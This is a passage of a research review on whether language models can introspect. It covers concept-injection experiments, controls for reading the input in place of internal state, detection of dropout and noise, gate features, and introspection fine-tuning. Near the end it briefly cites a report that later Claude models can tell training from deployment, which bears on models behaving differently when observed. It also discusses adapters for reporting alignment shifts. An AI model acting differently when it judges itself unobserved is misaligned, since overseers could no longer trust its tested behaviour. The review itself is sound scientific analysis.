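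Some of their controls weaken even the evidence that the model notices an injected thought. At one of the settings where detection was most convincing, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the original question more often than to either of these, so some effect remained. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that the researchers had injected a thought into a different model as to say yes to the original question.

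Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice a real change in themselves and then invent an account of it. This is a serious problem for a reasoner that wants to classify its thoughts. If Qwen kept a log of its injected thoughts, "apple" would be by far the most common entry. Qwen could then conclude that its stray thoughts are mostly about apples, and more such records would seem to confirm this. The reasoner would be better off recording "unusual state, content unknown", because it would at least know what was missing.

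### Reading the input instead of the state

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, examines whether models could pass tests of introspection without using information about themselves. It re-examines an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who recorded a model's activations while it read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They measured how far the activations for each sentence lay along a chosen direction, and labelled the sentence high or low accordingly. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and had it label new ones. Since the labels came from the model's own activations, its success looked like introspection.

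But the labels also fitted the sentences. One direction separated wrong actions from harmless ones, so anyone reading the examples could tell that one label meant "wrong". Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the "wrong" and "harmless" labels before they calculated the direction. The new direction was still a definite feature of the model's activations, but it no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the score it would get by always giving the more common label.

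Ji-An's team had found other directions without using such labels. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's initial encoding of the words, before any layer had processed them. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

They found the same problem in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which gave models false claims, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The study measured how strongly a model's activations supported the answer it had learned in training, and asked the model to predict which of three groups this score fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A classifier that saw only two names from the claim, such as France and Rome, was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma, so the models' results aren't evidence of privileged access.

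Concept injection avoids this objection because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues worry instead that a model in Lindsey's experiment could give the right answers by detecting either that someone had altered its activations or that something was unusual, since both were true on exactly the same trials.

To separate the two, they added trials in which they didn't touch the activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections fairly well, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text is manipulating me" as a third possible answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version.

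Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could know what state it was in without knowing where the state came from, just as someone on a boat can notice that she is dizzy without knowing whether the cause is the waves or alcohol. They also think that models could probably learn to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation. They conclude that success in the original test doesn't prove that a model is monitoring its activations.

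Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it without directly translating it into words. This is partly a disagreement about the word "introspection", but they also provide relevant evidence. They asked models which of ten tokens in a prompt had altered activations. When they left the activations alone and put the concept words into the text instead, the models seldom picked out those tokens. An odd word in a list therefore didn't have the same effect as an injection, though an instruction to be obsessed with something might have had.

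If the robot's estimate for Mill Lane looks strange, the robot has to find out whether the street has changed or its own planner has gone wrong, because it would need a new map in the first case and a repair in the second.

### Changes that mean nothing

An injected concept pushes a model towards particular words, so a model that names the concept may not have recognised the injection. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoid this problem by making changes that have no meaning and so don't push the model towards any particular word. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each activation.

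The tests covered eight open models with between 8 and 36 billion parameters. When the researchers altered a model's activations for one of two sentences and asked the model which one they had altered, every model was at least about 80% accurate, and most reached 100%. The models also answered perfectly when asked which sentence was about animals, until the changes became strong enough to impair them, so they weren't just picking the altered sentence regardless of the question.

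The researchers then showed each model a single sentence and asked it whether they had altered anything. When they had altered nothing, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. Most models said yes at least 66% of the time under the strongest dropout and at least 95.9% of the time under the strongest noise. With the same changes, no model said yes more than 17.1% of the time to questions whose correct answer was clearly "no", such as whether an English sentence was in French.

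The models had much more difficulty identifying which change they had undergone. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate for both kinds as the changes got stronger. Qwen3-32B strongly preferred the answer "dropout", and even with strong noise it answered "noise" only 14.5% of the time. When the researchers offered the labels "masking" and "jitter" instead, it identified noise correctly in up to 86.7% of cases. They also tried 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", and none produced the same pattern. These two models therefore seem to connect the changes in their activations with the meanings of the labels, but the researchers can't explain how.

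In Ferrara's experiment, by contrast, models did about as well as guessing at detecting changes to their activations. He altered the activations of eight open models while they worked on ordinary test questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the chance that a model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen altered run than to an unaltered one was 0.5007, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

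The models did contain the information. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a simple formula that reads information from a model's activations, on each of two models. The probes detected the changes with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. Another model, trained to make this kind of report, got all 200 test trials right. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but it was less confident in that answer when Ferrara had altered its activations. The chance that its confidence distinguished an altered run from an unaltered one was 0.647. Proust describes a similar split in young children, whose gaze tracked their accuracy better than what they said.

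Differences in method could explain much of the conflict. Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters. Fornasiere and colleagues tested larger ones, and for the yes-or-no question they used only strengths at which each model could already locate a change. Comparing two sentences is also easier than judging one state with nothing to compare it with. Together, the results suggest that some models can report large disturbances under good conditions, but that relying on a model to mention a subtle one would be unwise.

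### How a change becomes a report

Ferrara's results suggest that the difficulty lies somewhere between the internal change and the model's answer. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced part of this path in Gemma3-27B. They found two groups of features (recurring patterns of activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken) that help determine whether the model reports an injection.

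"Gate" features make the model answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates many "evidence carriers" in the layers just after the injection, and these weaken the gates. If the gates become weak enough, the model can answer "yes". Each of the hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers has only a small effect. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these carriers act on many of the same gates.

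The researchers tested this by intervening on the gates. When they injected a concept but returned the gates to normal, the model noticed 10.1% of the injections instead of 39.5%. When they injected nothing but copied in gate activity from trials with an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. To test separately whether the model could name the injected concept, they made it begin its answer with "yes". Returning the gates to normal then reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models often notice a change without knowing what it was.

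Training also affects whether a model reports injections. The base version of Gemma, which hasn't been trained as an assistant, claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not one had been injected.

Another model, OLMo, first claimed to detect thoughts reliably more often with an injection than without one after a training stage called direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. Macar and colleagues reproduced this with 5,000 pairs of answers, after which the difference was 14.4 percentage points. When they trained OLMo only to imitate the better answers, it claimed to detect thoughts more often when none had been injected. Learning from comparisons probably helps a model learn to answer "no" consistently unless there is evidence of an injected thought.

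The same default may also hide successful detections. Training models to refuse some requests may also lead them to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity behind refusals from Gemma, it detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found signs of something similar in trials where their models answered "no". In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal, but the later layers suppressed this.

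In September 2026, Zou and colleagues traced how three smaller models report where a change is. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. About 3–4% of the heads strongly influence whether the model reports a change. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select the position it reports.

To show that these are separate jobs, the researchers combined signals from two runs with injections at different positions. One run supplied the output of the heads that influence whether the model reports a change, and the other supplied the output of the router heads. The models named the injection position from the router heads' run in about 38–40% of trials and the other position in 3–5%. The robot could fail in a similar way if one component correctly registered that a guess had gone wrong, but another attached the error to the wrong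 guess.

Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that the models located well with ones they located badly. The two groups differed only slightly in how much the injections changed the activations that these heads read, and more in how well the changes matched what the heads respond to. A large disturbance can therefore go unreported if the model has no suitable way to read it.

Location is a fairly easy thing to report, however. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, published in November, altered one of nine sentences and compared a linear probe with the model's own answer:

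| OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance is 11.1%, so the information was available long before the model could report it. Fornasiere and colleagues also found that base models can locate a change, which means this ability, unlike the reliable "no", doesn't depend on assistant training.

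Rubin and colleagues found traces of the location even in untrained networks with random weights. A probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time in these networks, compared with 11.5% when nothing had changed. A model that reports the location has learned to use one of these traces, but it may have no access to the reasoning behind its answers.

### Training models to report their states

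If a model's internal states contain information that it fails to report, training might teach it to do so. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, first had to find a test that small models couldn't pass by favouring "yes". In Llama-3.1-8B, injection made the model more inclined to say that it detected a thought, but it also made the model more inclined, by almost exactly the same amount, to answer "yes" to "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The two effects had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 settings.

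They therefore trained models to say which of ten sentences they had altered. Afterwards they also tested the models on a task that they hadn't trained, which was to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. These are the average scores across layers and strengths before training and after the most successful version of it:

| | Find the altered sentence (chance 10%) | Find the stronger injection (chance 50%) |
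|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% → 60.6% | 30.2% → 52.2% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% → 34.7% | 41.6% → 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% → 28.3% | 44.1% → 48.1% |

The training clearly worked on the task itself, especially for the smallest model. But the average scores give little support to Hahami and colleagues' conclusion that the improvement carries over to the second task, or to their suggestion that the model has learned a general way to read disturbances in its activations. After training, Llama 1B was barely better than chance on the second task, and the larger models did worse. Before training, Llama 1B scored 30.2%, which means it usually picked the weaker injection, so the training may have done little more than remove that tendency. Llama 1B did improve to 100% at its best layer and injection strength, but the larger models had already reached 100% at their best settings without training.

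Training carries over better when the question stays the same and only the concept is new. Macar and colleagues trained a single pattern and added it to Gemma's activations throughout. On 100 concepts not used in training, the pattern raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by about 55, with no false alarms. They also describe a study by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa, whose trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named 71.2%. So models don't have to guess wrong as often as they do without training.

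A trained report can still be right for the wrong reason. Zilu Tang and colleagues, cited by Rubin and colleagues, found that accurate reports of an internal signal can depend on other signals that usually accompany it. For example, the robot might learn to report "low confidence" whenever the camera image is dark. Its reports would be accurate until it became confident about something in the dark. Tang's team reduced the problem by training on cases in which they had altered the signal directly.

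Other researchers train models to describe lasting changes in behaviour instead of temporary states. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that starts with many versions of one model, each given different further training. Researchers train one add-on, an "introspection adapter", to make these versions answer questions about how their behaviour has changed, then attach it to a version that wasn't part of the training. The answers are supposed to be general claims, such as that the model has become reckless, but the adapter learns to produce them from examples paired with the right description, which doesn't require observing the model's decisions.

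### From single states to general claims

Nearly all the injection experiments concern one state at a time, such as a thought about bread. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside models that report a general tendency. They repeated Plunkett's experiment, in which models learn the hidden preferences of invented characters, without training the models to report those preferences.

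Qwen3-32B learned to choose well long before it could accurately report the preferences behind its choices. Early in training, those preferences had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but only 0.25 with the ones the model reported. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

The researchers think this happened because the preferences moved to earlier layers, where the machinery that produces reports could use them. To test this, they trained the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It couldn't describe its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 layers, but its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

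They also measured which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and for reporting. In models with accurate reports, layer 38 mattered most for both. In models with inaccurate reports, layer 38 mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. On a scale where 1 means the same parts matter in the same proportions, the similarity between the two tasks averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others.

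This is good evidence that the accurate reports depend on some of the same stored information as the choices, and that the models were not just repeating a description they had learned separately. But the robot whose planner and speech program both read the same number for boldness would also pass this test, even though its self-description isn't a self-generalisation.

Fornasiere and colleagues came closer to testing induction. They showed a model one sentence with dropout and another with noise, told it which was which, and asked it to label a new sentence. Most of the models became more accurate with more examples, and three averaged more than 75% correct with up to nine pairs. The researchers applied the changes at random, so a classifier that saw only the text couldn't have predicted the labels. Ji-An's experiment lacked this control. When the researchers swapped the two labels, the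 Qwen models learned less well, which suggests that they already partly associated each label with its state.

The models used examples of their own states to classify a new one, which is part of what the robot has to do with its guesses. However, the researchers chose the two classes, supplied the correct labels and kept all the examples available to the models. The models also didn't have to state a conclusion about a whole class of their states.

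Generalisations from reports of single states would also be skewed by a monitor that misses some thoughts more often than others. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected 97% of injections of "trees" and none of "monuments". If it had both thoughts equally often and kept a log of the thoughts it detected, it would conclude that it thinks about trees but never about monuments. Weighting the log's entries couldn't correct this, because none of them would be about monuments.

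Newer models may do better. The most recent models in these studies were open ones such as Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma 4 family. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models that Lindsey tested, date from 2025. Fornasiere and colleagues quote Anthropic's June 2026 report that later Claude models can distinguish training from deployment. The models might do this from the tasks they receive, so this ability isn't evidence that they observe their own activations.

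To test self-generalisation directly, a researcher could plant many states in a model and ask it about the pattern. For example, the researcher could inject the concept "sea" while the model processes forty sentences, but only during the twenty that mention money, and then ask when the thoughts about the sea occurred. Nothing in the text would reveal the answer, so the model would have to notice the thoughts, label them correctly and remember them. None of the studies described here did this. At Opus 4.1's rate of noticing and naming injected thoughts, a model would register only about four of the twenty.
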